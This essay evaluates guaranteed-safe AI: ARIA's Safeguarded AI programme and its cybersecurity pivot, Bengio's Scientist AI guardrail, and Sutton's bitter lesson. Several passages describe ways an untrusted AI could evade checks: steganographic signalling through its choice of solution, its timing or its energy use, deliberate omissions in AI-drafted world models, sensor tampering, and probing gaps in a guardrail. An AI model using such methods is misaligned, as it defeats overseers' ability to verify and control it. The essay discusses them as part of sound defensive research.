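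For larger systems, the certificate may be a neural network. Ammann's thesis describes functions that play the same role as the battery's $T - 45$ but are too complicated to write by hand. Developers train a network to represent such a function, and a small, trusted checker then confirms that the function has the required properties. This part of the workflow fits Sutton's advice best.

The proof checker then accepts or rejects the certificate. Ammann's call for cybersecurity proposals says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the proof if the checker's kernel is sound, but not of the world model, which experts have to audit because the kernel can't check it.

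A valid proof also doesn't prevent an AI system from hiding a message in its choice among several valid solutions. Ammann suggests asking for a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. The battery has many safe charging rules, so the engineers would have to ask for something more specific, such as the fastest safe one. A commenter noted that the time an AI system takes to answer, or the energy it uses, could also carry information.

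Finally, the operators deploy the charger, perhaps for a limited period after which they must verify it again or shut it down. If the runtime monitor raises an alarm and the backup controller takes over, the engineers can correct the model and repeat the process.

Hatfield-Dodds commented that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This would be a good objection to an unconditional guarantee, but the proposals don't offer one.

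His other two complaints are harder to answer. He wrote that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He also considered the approach "vaporware" without a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA and others that should serve as tests.

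### What ARIA has paid for

ARIA published its first thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, when Dalrymple directed the programme. He planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped these demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

The plan had three parts. The first, "scaffolding", covered the languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, to define languages for use by "teams of humans – and, later, AI systems", in the words of Ammann's list of funded projects. In February 2025, ARIA opened a call for software developers to build on the theory. The call had a budget of £14.2m for an expected three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

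For the second part, machine learning, ARIA intended to give £18m to a single non-profit to develop the AI capabilities the workflow needed. In the first phase, ARIA planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to Ammann's archive of funding calls.

The third part covered applications, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on it by April 2025, two of them led from Oxford.

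ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before the year ended. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. Shortly before the deadline for full proposals, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive soon agreed to stop. Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon "by default".

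The £18m went to the first part, which ARIA broadened beyond physical control systems to include software and hardware verification. Dalrymple thought that AI companies might use the finished tools to train their models, because a trusted kernel requires correctness in every case and so is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Lean's bugs of July 2026 suggest that a kernel can still be fooled.

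In 2026, ARIA also changed the applications part. It dropped a planned second phase for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects run to completion. The original demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, which would matter most if developers kept their most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA said it made the change because fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might do this.

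Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, Ammann succeeded him as director, and in May 2026 she published a new thesis with new numbering.

| First thesis, early 2024 | What ARIA did | Second thesis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Area 1: Scaffolding | Broadened it and added the £18m | Technical Area 1: Tooling |
| Technical Area 2: Machine learning | Cancelled it in November 2025 | (none) |
| Technical Area 3: Applications | Dropped the second phase for physical systems | Technical Area 2: Applications, starting with cybersecurity |

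Work on tooling now has four branches. Theorists are looking for a common mathematical foundation for combining different kinds of model, such as a model of a program and a model of the motor it controls. Software developers are building a database for formal artifacts that can reject a new entry unless it comes with a proof, so that many AI agents can work in parallel without corrupting each other's results. Others study how people can steer and audit the agents' work. The fourth branch concerns institutions, including who decides what risk is acceptable and how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system under review.

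Ammann now expects AI agents rather than people to be the heaviest users of these languages, a reversal since the first theory projects. A small human team would oversee a much larger number of agents.

The cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026 offered £20m. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of security-critical software. Independent attackers, who can watch the whole process, spend the seventh week trying to break it. In the eighth week, the team studies the attackers' report and picks a new target, usually a more ambitious one.

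The budgets suit a method that relies on computation, whereas Cyc spent its money on years of human work. Ammann expected a typical team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. Eight cycles fit between the planned start in September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so a team could spend up to £1.6m of its £2.5m to £3.5m grant on computing.

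ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22m, more than a third of the programme's £59m. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the projects started on schedule, the first attack week falls in mid-October 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

### Confirmation or concession

At first, the pivot seems to confirm Ammann's reply. In early 2025 she wrote that AI progress seemed poised to solve large parts of the modelling problem. Later that year, her programme was confident enough of this to decline to spend £18m on the same goal. ARIA also applied the bitter lesson to its own work, since the cancelled project was a specialised effort that general models threatened to overtake.

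But the decision rested on a forecast by people who already believed the reply. Dalrymple expected the capabilities to arrive, and METR's measurements cover work on software, so they are weak evidence about whether a general model can draft a sound world model of a power grid. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question how much AI can help, which depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity money, she concedes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

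The pivot also changed the reply in a way that makes it less safe. In 2025, Ammann wanted *narrow* AI systems, trained to be good at the modelling language, to help the experts. Such a system would have little opportunity to scheme. Now general frontier models, which the framework treats as untrustworthy, are to do the drafting. If a model drafts the description of the world that people will later use to check its plans, auditors have to catch deliberate omissions as well as mistakes.

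The pivot is weak evidence against explicit world models, although critics could read it as a concession because a specialised effort was overtaken within two years. General models threatened to overtake the training of specialised AI systems, but they didn't make hand-written world models or proofs obsolete.

The narrower choice of applications is a better argument. An energy network's world model has to include weather, demand and the people who run the grid, while the cybersecurity call covers only what code does when bits arrive through a wire. Ammann says this can in principle be described completely, and she excludes attacks that trick staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Dickson had already granted that formal verification works on software. Verified software could therefore show that AI has cut the labour of verification, but it would be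 little evidence that anyone can model a hospital accurately enough.

Some modelling is still needed. A processor's behaviour is often defined only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, and a team must turn that prose into mathematics before it can prove anything about how the program actually runs.

ARIA cited the urgency of cyberattacks, and Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology. ARIA did not say that the physical world models had failed. Both reasons are believable, but a programme that was having problems with its physical models might have given the same ones. The nine earlier teams have not yet supplied the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, and ARIA has not reported that they can't.

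ARIA conceded most to the objection that learned systems would overtake its approach. Its first thesis depended on getting gatekeepers into use before very capable AI was widely available without them. Developers released such AI first, without waiting for anyone to write down a model of the world, as the critics had argued they would. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

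The new aim is to protect the software that society depends on, including from attackers who use AI. This doesn't require AI companies to accept any guarantee. A commenter on Ammann's 2025 essay thought better software security would be great but was not really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it would make powerful models harder to steal and untrusted ones easier to contain. Both are useful, but much weaker than a proof that a powerful AI system will do no harm in the world.

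Ammann still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December.

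## A third position: learn the world model and bound its errors

The critics and Ammann argue about world models that people can read. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a design that might not need such a model. A neural network would learn from data how the world might work, as Sutton recommended. The guarantee would come from how the system handles its remaining uncertainty.

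Bengio described the idea in February 2024 as a "cautious scientist AI", later shortened to Scientist AI. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* argues that people cannot risk confidently wrong predictions about harm from a superintelligent AI. A single learned model can easily make such predictions. For example, it may predict that a battery will stay cool even though another model that fits the same data equally well predicts a fire. Scientist AI would therefore consider many explanations at once and weight each by the evidence for it.

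### A distribution over theories

In this design, a *theory* is a possible world model, which gives a probability to everything that might be observed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, weight theories by Bayes' rule. For a theory $\tau$ and data $D$ made up of independent observations $z$, the rule is

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_{z \in D} P_{\tau'}(z)}$$

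The *prior*, $P(\tau)$, is the theory's weight before any data arrive. The product is the probability the theory assigned to the observed data. The denominator adds up the numerators for all the theories, so that the weights sum to 1. The result is the *posterior*, the theory's weight after the data.

The denominator causes the difficulty. Anyone can work out the top line for one theory, but nobody can add up the top lines of all possible theories of a hospital. Developers would instead train a neural network, $q$, to propose theories about as often as their posterior weights warrant. A second part of the system would then answer questions by averaging over the proposed theories:

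$$P(y \mid x, D) \approx \sum_\tau q(\tau \mid D)\, P_\tau(y \mid x, D)$$

Here $x$ might be "the charger uses full current for ten minutes" and $y$ might be "the battery overheats". Most of the computation happens during training, and the trained network can then propose theories quickly.

This fits the bitter lesson well, because more computation should bring the network closer to the posterior, and more data should bring the posterior closer to the truth. People still choose the prior and the data and define what counts as harm, but they don't write equations for batteries or patients.

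### The cautious choice among plausible theories

Averaging across theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee always followed its most worried member, it would never underestimate the risk, but it might never approve anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the data.

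As an example with invented numbers, suppose a battery has warmed up slightly faster than usual, and three theories might explain why. An AI charger proposes charging at full current for ten minutes, and the engineers allow at most a 5 per cent chance of overheating.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the readings | Posterior | Chance of overheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy cells | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.1% |
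| Aged cells | 30% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| One damaged cell | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Multiplying each prior by the probability of the readings gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum, 0.30, gives the posteriors. The average chance of overheating is about 4 per cent. A *guardrail* (a check that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high) would allow full current if it used this average.

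A cautious guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the damaged-cell theory's 30 per cent chance of harm and blocks the charger. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the chosen theory predicts at least as high a chance of harm as the true theory. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. They don't establish how many observations are enough.

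A charger's readings aren't independent, because each depends on earlier choices of current. For such data, they rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, and let $\delta$ be the chance of failure that people will accept. If

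$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail's figure is never below the true theory's.

The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. When this holds, the guardrail never drops the true theory, so the highest figure among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's.

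In the battery example, suppose the engineers want the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability even if the cell is damaged. They need $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The guardrail then blocks full current until new readings lower the probability of the damaged-cell theory to below roughly 0.5 per cent. Because there are only three theories, the engineers can be cautious by using the smallest prior in the table. An infinite set of theories has no smallest prior, so they would have to guess how low the true theory's prior might be.

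The cautious rule also helps when an AI system could tamper with its own sensors. One theory might count a battery as overheated when it *is* too hot, and another when the thermometer *records* that it is too hot. No data can distinguish the two theories while the thermometer works. But with a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will very probably keep both, and if the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the system's initial attempt to tamper. Averaging over the theories might give the first one too little weight to block that attempt.

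### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten on-or-off features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible patterns, and each is a theory of how the machine pays. Some arms pay more than others, but the machine explodes if a single payout is too large. An agent makes up to 25 pulls, and a guardrail can forbid any of them.

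Over 10,000 rounds, a guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ blocked almost every pull, which kept both the deaths and the winnings low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few pulls, and the agent often died. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

The experiment therefore gives little practical reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average. It was also an easy test, because the computer could update all 1,024 probabilities exactly and drew the hidden pattern from the same prior the agent used. It did not test how well a neural network would approximate the posterior over theories of how a hospital works.

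The results also show the limits of checking one action at a time. One guardrail used the true pattern and allowed any pull with at most a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, but the agent still died often. If each of the 25 pulls carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 per cent.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. Bengio told the organisation 80,000 Hours that building honesty into an AI system would also make it safe.

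*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design so far. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. A second network, the Explainer, generates statements that might be relevant to the question, such as "one cell is damaged". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these and can average over several sets of them. This design uses fragments of theories instead of the complete theories that the 2024 paper averaged over, because a complete causal model of the world would be too large to write out.

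The training data separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the data record that they wrote it. The Explainer must generate "the Earth is flat" as one possible reason they wrote it, and the Predictor learns to give that claim a very low probability. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from what people write without imitating them.

LawZero also forbids any training signal that depends on what the Predictor's answers bring about in the world. The Predictor may learn to forecast that an answer would cause a panic, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing one. Bengio and colleagues expect this to keep the Predictor from developing goals of its own. They offer a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

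$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the resulting chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. But nobody can compute either factor in practice, and the argument that they are small is informal. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a chatbot that does severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make all 10,000. They point out that the theorem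 doesn't assume independence. A real network's mistakes could easily be related, because a Predictor that failed to recognise emotional dependence might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason.

The theorem also covers less than the 2024 bound. It concerns Predictors that are dangerous when judged by the exact posterior, and leaves out errors caused by too little data or computation. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly can miss it.

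LawZero has published no measurements of a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper sets requirements for preparing the data but gives no finished procedure. LawZero does list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed the models' internal activations, the models could often identify which sentence they had been processing at the time. The result is relevant to whether a model could detect that it was in training, but the experiment didn't test the new design. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

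### Three objections

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 paper, accepts the paper's main results and objects mainly to their assumptions.

The true theory may not be among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that knows only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. If the first theory puts the chance of heads at 60 per cent and the second at 40 per cent, seeing 20 more heads than tails makes the first more than 3,000 times as probable as the second. Differences of that size are common in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, so the system will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other, however long it watches.

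Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI can express theories in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which covers every known scientific model. The prior favours short theories but gives every theory some weight. This makes it much less likely that the truth is missing from the theories it considers.

However, the reply makes the cautious rule harder to use. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of code. Its prior is then about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. The guardrail must therefore consider every theory that predicts harm, unless the data have made that theory extremely improbable. A thousand observations that each halved a false theory's odds would nearly be enough to exclude it, and a battery supplies that many readings in a day. But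 if a false theory differs from its rivals only about a rare catastrophe, ordinary data won't lower its odds against them. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could show the system which actions are harmless.

The loose battery model, under which no charging rule was provably safe, had the same defect. Learning reduces uncertainty where data is plentiful, but there is little data about the disasters people most want to prevent.

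Another objection is that nobody has proved how close the network comes to the posterior. If the network never proposes the damaged-cell theory, the cautious estimate falls from 30 per cent to 2, and the guardrail lets the charger proceed. An agent might also learn to look for such gaps. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior, and leave for future work how far off it is after a given amount of training. They would allow for the error with wide safety margins and by having the system decline to answer when it is too uncertain, but choosing a margin requires knowing roughly how large the error is.

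*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes how to measure language models' errors by comparing their probabilities with those from an exact Bayesian calculation. It also tests whether the models' beliefs would lead them to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. These tests could expose a poor approximation, but they need problems small enough to have an exact answer.

This differs greatly from Ammann's plan, in which a small program checks the work of a powerful AI system that nobody trusts. Bengio told journalists that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. People would therefore have to trust a network as large and complicated as the one they were worried about. LawZero's training method might give them better reasons to trust it, but they couldn't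 read it.

The theories may also be unreadable. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons feed into the final answer. An explanation that sounded good but didn't support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They concede that the network could still contain beliefs that never appear in words. The system can also answer without using the Explainer. Even a faithful explanation covers only one answer, so reading it checks much less than an audit of the model would.

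### Compared with an audited model

Scientist AI fits the definition of guaranteed-safe AI. If people can query the probability it assigns to established scientific theories, it belongs at about level 2 of Dalrymple and colleagues' world-model scale, one level below a fully audited model. If its theories stay hidden in the network's weights, it belongs at level 1. Its verifier would reach only level 6 on their verifier scale, and even that depends on convergence, which is so far an assumption.

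Full audits are mainly useful for finding what everyone has left out. The battery's world model included, in one line, the assumption that the air never gets above 30 °C, so a question about a metal shed was enough to correct it. A learned system might spread the same assumption over thousands of theories, and nobody would know where to look. The engineers would also lose the two lines of arithmetic that covered every minute of the charge, and would have to rely on a new estimate for each action.

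That is a bad exchange for the battery. But nobody has an audited model for an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people, and there a calibrated warning that a piece of advice might be dangerous would improve on the testing that developers rely on now. LawZero has not yet shown that its system can give such warnings.

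## What the bitter lesson rules out: writing artifacts or checking them

In Bengio's design a network learns the world model, which follows Sutton's advice more closely than Ammann's design does but may leave people with no model they can read. Whether guaranteed-safe AI has to give up a readable model depends on what the bitter lesson rules out.

Sutton's essay doesn't mention proofs, specifications or safety, so anyone who applies it to them has to choose which of its claims to carry over. One is that people should not write the content of an AI system themselves. Another is that what a mind knows is too complicated to fit into a few readable concepts. A third is that methods which need more human hours to grow fall behind those which need more computation. AI-drafted artifacts that people check fit the first claim fairly well but are harder to reconcile with the other two.

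### Who writes the content

Sutton accepts that minds need good approximations of the world, but insists that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". If that is the lesson, AI-drafted artifacts are consistent with it. Ammann's reply that learning and search do the drafting is then a good one, even though the resulting artifacts are symbolic. The chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 also worked with symbols, searching through exact board positions using rules its programmers had written.

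However, the likely drafters are language models, which learn from human writing. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel told Sutton that people cite his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it an interesting question whether the models are a case of the lesson, since they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson. A language model's draft description of a hospital would mostly rearrange what doctors have written, so he might count it as indirect human authorship.

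That helps cardiologists audit the document, because they can only judge a model written in terms they know. It would be a defect in a system meant to discover new medicine.

Patel also suggested that once AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers will grow as fast as computation, so it might make sense to have millions of them craft specialised solutions. This is close to having AI draft the artifacts. Sutton saw no reason to bring in other agents' expertise, because AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience. But he then called the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history, which "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". Critics who cite it against AI-drafted artifacts therefore have to show that its causes still operate.

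### What form the content takes

Sutton's advice to stop looking for simple ways to think about space and objects can be read in two ways. He lists them among the things people should not *build in*, which is again about authorship. But his reason, that their complexity is endless, holds whoever does the writing. If a house has endless relevant detail, ten pages by an AI system will leave out about as much as ten pages by an engineer.

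A sound overapproximation can leave out detail, as Ammann argued, but someone has to find out in each domain whether a short one can be tight enough to permit useful actions. Sutton's four histories don't help answer this question, because the researchers in them aimed for accuracy rather than soundness.

Sutton has since put the argument about complexity more strongly. According to the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed hold that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so approximations need continuous updating. They call this the *big world hypothesis*. In 2025, Sutton used it to explain why new employees become useful only after learning about their particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

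This is awkward for certificates, since each one applies to only one world model. When the engineers raised the permitted air temperature for the van in the shed, they had to find a new charging rule and redo both sums, which took minutes. A hospital changes its drugs, staff and equipment all the time, and each change could invalidate part of a proof. AI systems might redo the proofs overnight, but somebody would also have to audit the changes to the world model.

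Sutton accepts world models in principle. His standard design for an agent has four parts: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component, and a *transition model* that predicts what each action will lead to. The transition model does the job of a world model in guaranteed-safe AI, except that the agent learns it and people don't have to be able to read it. When an observation contradicts the model, Sutton's agent changes the model and continues, whereas a guaranteed-safe system hands control to the backup and people then decide what was wrong.

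### What has to grow

Patel put a third version of the lesson to Sutton, who agreed with it: tuning by human researchers works, but it scales much worse than computation. Patel later restated the lesson in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* as advice to find the techniques that use computation most effectively and scalably. This version is the most useful one for judging guaranteed-safe AI, because we can ask of each artifact whether people have to work twice as long on it when the system becomes twice as large.

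The human work of checking a proof doesn't have to grow with its length. A proof can become a thousand times longer while people still read only the theorem and trust the same small proof-checking kernel. But if experts audit a world model in full, they have to read every line. Suppose a model takes 100 hours to write and 20 to review. If AI does all the writing, the experts still have 20 hours of review, and more computation won't reduce that. Reviewing a model with 30 million rules, as many as Cyc has, would take a million hours at two minutes a rule, or about 500 person-years. Experts might be able to check only samples or use AI help, so the result depends heavily on how review effort grows in practice.

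Sutton's *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), written long before the 2019 essay, proposes that an AI system can build up and keep only as much knowledge as it can check by itself. His slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". Using Cyc as an example, he argued that a knowledge system will stay brittle and "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand themselves" as long as people have to find its errors.

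These remarks are a better argument against guaranteed-safe AI than anything in *The Bitter Lesson*, because they apply to checking as well as writing. If Sutton was right, a world model that depends on human auditors can't get much larger than one people write themselves, even if an AI system drafts it.

The same principle favours proofs, because an AI system can use a proof assistant to check whether a proof is correct, as often as needed, without human help. But Sutton wanted AI systems to check themselves so that people wouldn't have to, whereas guaranteed-safe AI needs a checker that the AI system can't influence. In 2025, Sutton described a related danger, that an AI copying in what another AI had learned might import something harmful that would change it or take it over. He expected this to become a big concern.

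In a note written the day before the self-verification essay, Sutton (2001) observed that knowledge is often short to write down but very complex to verify, as with "there is a book on the table". Certificates are hard to write and easy to check, but the battery's world model includes an assumption that fits Sutton's description. The assumption that the air never gets above 30 °C was quick to write, but checking it would mean measuring the temperature in every shed in August.

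### Three systems that combined rules with learning

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the bitter lesson extends beyond the problems on which it has held. Part of the answer comes from three Google DeepMind systems, each of which combined exact rules with learning in a different way.

| System | What people supplied | What the system learned | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
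| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules of the game | Which positions are good and which moves to examine | The rules |
| MuZero (2019) | A game to practise on | The same, and what each move leads to | The game program |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Lean, and formal statements of contest problems | Which proof steps to try | Lean's kernel |

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of Go, chess and shogi, though Sutton praises it for doing without human knowledge. It used the rules as a perfect world model to work out where any sequence of moves would lead. They didn't hold it back, because they contain no advice on how to play well and can't be wrong about the game they define. Structure supplied by people is therefore compatible with scaling when it is exact and complete.

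Few other domains have such rules. Sutton wrote in 2001 that programmers could easily enter the consequences of every legal chess move, but that most everyday actions have uncertain outcomes. His example was taking a bagel to a colleague's office without knowing whether she will be there.

MuZero seems to support the critics because it shows that a system can perform well without a supplied model, but it does not show that such a system is safe. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and still matched AlphaZero at Go and chess. It also learned dozens of Atari video games for which nobody had written out the rules. But its internal model only had to predict what mattered for choosing a move, such as who was likely to win. Nothing required it to represent the board in a form that anyone could recover. If a network learned about the battery in this way, it might charge it very well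 but contain no quantity that corresponds to temperature, so the engineers would have nothing to apply the 45 °C limit to. MuZero could also lose any number of practice games without harming anyone.

AlphaProof is the closest of the three to guaranteed-safe AI. A neural network learned which proof steps to try, and Lean, a proof assistant designed by people, accepted or rejected the results. Lean's kernel checks proofs without restricting how they are found, so the search can improve with more computation.

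Sutton approves of this arrangement. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk from June 2026 in which he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. He said ordinary language models produce variations but can't identify the good ones. He counted AlphaProof, AlphaZero and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery because they have some way of evaluating what they produce.

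But Lean could only check the statements it received. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, while a language model translated a far larger collection for training. A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, since the system can still practise on it. In a safety case, a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless and possibly dangerous.

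Mathematics also doesn't require a model of the physical world, which could be wrong. When Patel suggested extending the methods that worked on olympiad problems to other domains, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, and that "The empirical world has to be learned." In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier works out the consequences of assumptions and the world model describes the physical world, so AlphaProof is good evidence that AI can supply proofs at scale but hardly any evidence about world models.

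### Brooks and the human work that moves elsewhere

The roboticist Brooks replied to Sutton's 2019 essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that successful learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, now applied in a different place. Convolutional networks label images well partly because their designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the network's architecture and training regime, and label the examples. He thought these choices build in human knowledge as much as programming it directly would.

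He also gave an example of missing structure, a driving network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of images. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including the human work it makes less visible.

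Sutton now partly agrees with Brooks's description, though not with his conclusion. In 2025, he said that no automated method reliably makes a network generalise well, that is, use what it learns in one situation to do better in another. When networks do generalise well, he said, "The researchers did it." In 2026 he founded a company, Oak Lab, and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas". So he doesn't claim that more computation makes human ideas unnecessary, but he wants those ideas to go into how a system learns rather than what it knows.

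Brooks's accounting should apply to guaranteed-safe AI too. AI drafting moves human work from writing to reviewing, so it saves effort only if reviewing takes less work than writing would have.

A commenter on Brooks's post thought that both men were right. In the commenter's view, knowledge should be encoded so that it rules out incorrect solutions but no correct ones, and it is not at all obvious how to do that. A gatekeeper has the same problem. The rules of chess solve it perfectly, but the rule that limits the charger to a tenth of full current above 43 °C also rules out a good deal of safe charging.

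### Where data are scarce

Defenders of built-in structure often say that it keeps its advantage where data is scarce, and image recognition supports them. Vision transformers, a type of network introduced in 2020, lack most of the structure that Brooks praised in convolutional networks. They did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images but better after training on hundreds of millions, so Sutton was right about the long run.

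The battery shows why. Suppose the engineers know the form of their equation but not its two coefficients, $a$ for heating and $b$ for cooling:

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = a\,u_t - b\,(T_t - A_t) + d_t$$

They switch the charger off when the battery is 20 degrees warmer than the air, and it cools by about two degrees in a minute, so $b$ is about 0.1. They then apply full current to a battery at air temperature, and it warms by about two degrees, so $a$ is about 2. These two readings are enough for a rough model, which also predicts battery temperatures in the hot shed, where nobody has taken a reading. A network that had to learn the form of the equation would need far more data, some of it from hot sheds.

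But the equation may have the wrong form. A damaged cell can heat up faster the hotter it gets, which no choice of $a$ and $b$ can represent. If data about such cells are scarce, nobody will notice the error. Built-in structure therefore helps most where people have already tested it elsewhere. The cooling term is reasonably safe because engineers have measured it on many other objects, but nobody has a comparable law for how a crowd behaves in a fire. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly concedes that the approach best suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

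Sutton's remedy for scarce data is more experience, which an agent gets by trying things and seeing what works. That is a good way to learn Go, but a hospital can't let an AI system learn which doses are fatal by giving them to patients. A simulator would avoid the deaths, but Sutton thinks the world is far more complex than any simulator. His preferred method therefore often can't be used for rare disasters, and tested scientific structure may be the best option, though it still may not be good enough for a proof.

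### Winning and being safe

Sutton's examples all compare methods by performance, so it isn't obvious that they apply to a requirement for assurance. A checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks, just as a chess arbiter can spot a grandmaster's illegal move without being able to beat the grandmaster.

In another note from November 2001, Sutton (2001) complained that the field praised systems that worked well mainly because of their designers' insight into one problem. He wrote that, whatever the merits of this as engineering, for AI it matters how the system was made. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) criticises him for aiming to recreate the problem-solver rather than to solve problems. A company that runs a power grid doesn't have that aim, so Sutton's argument gives it no reason to avoid building in as much human insight as it likes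 if that keeps the power on.

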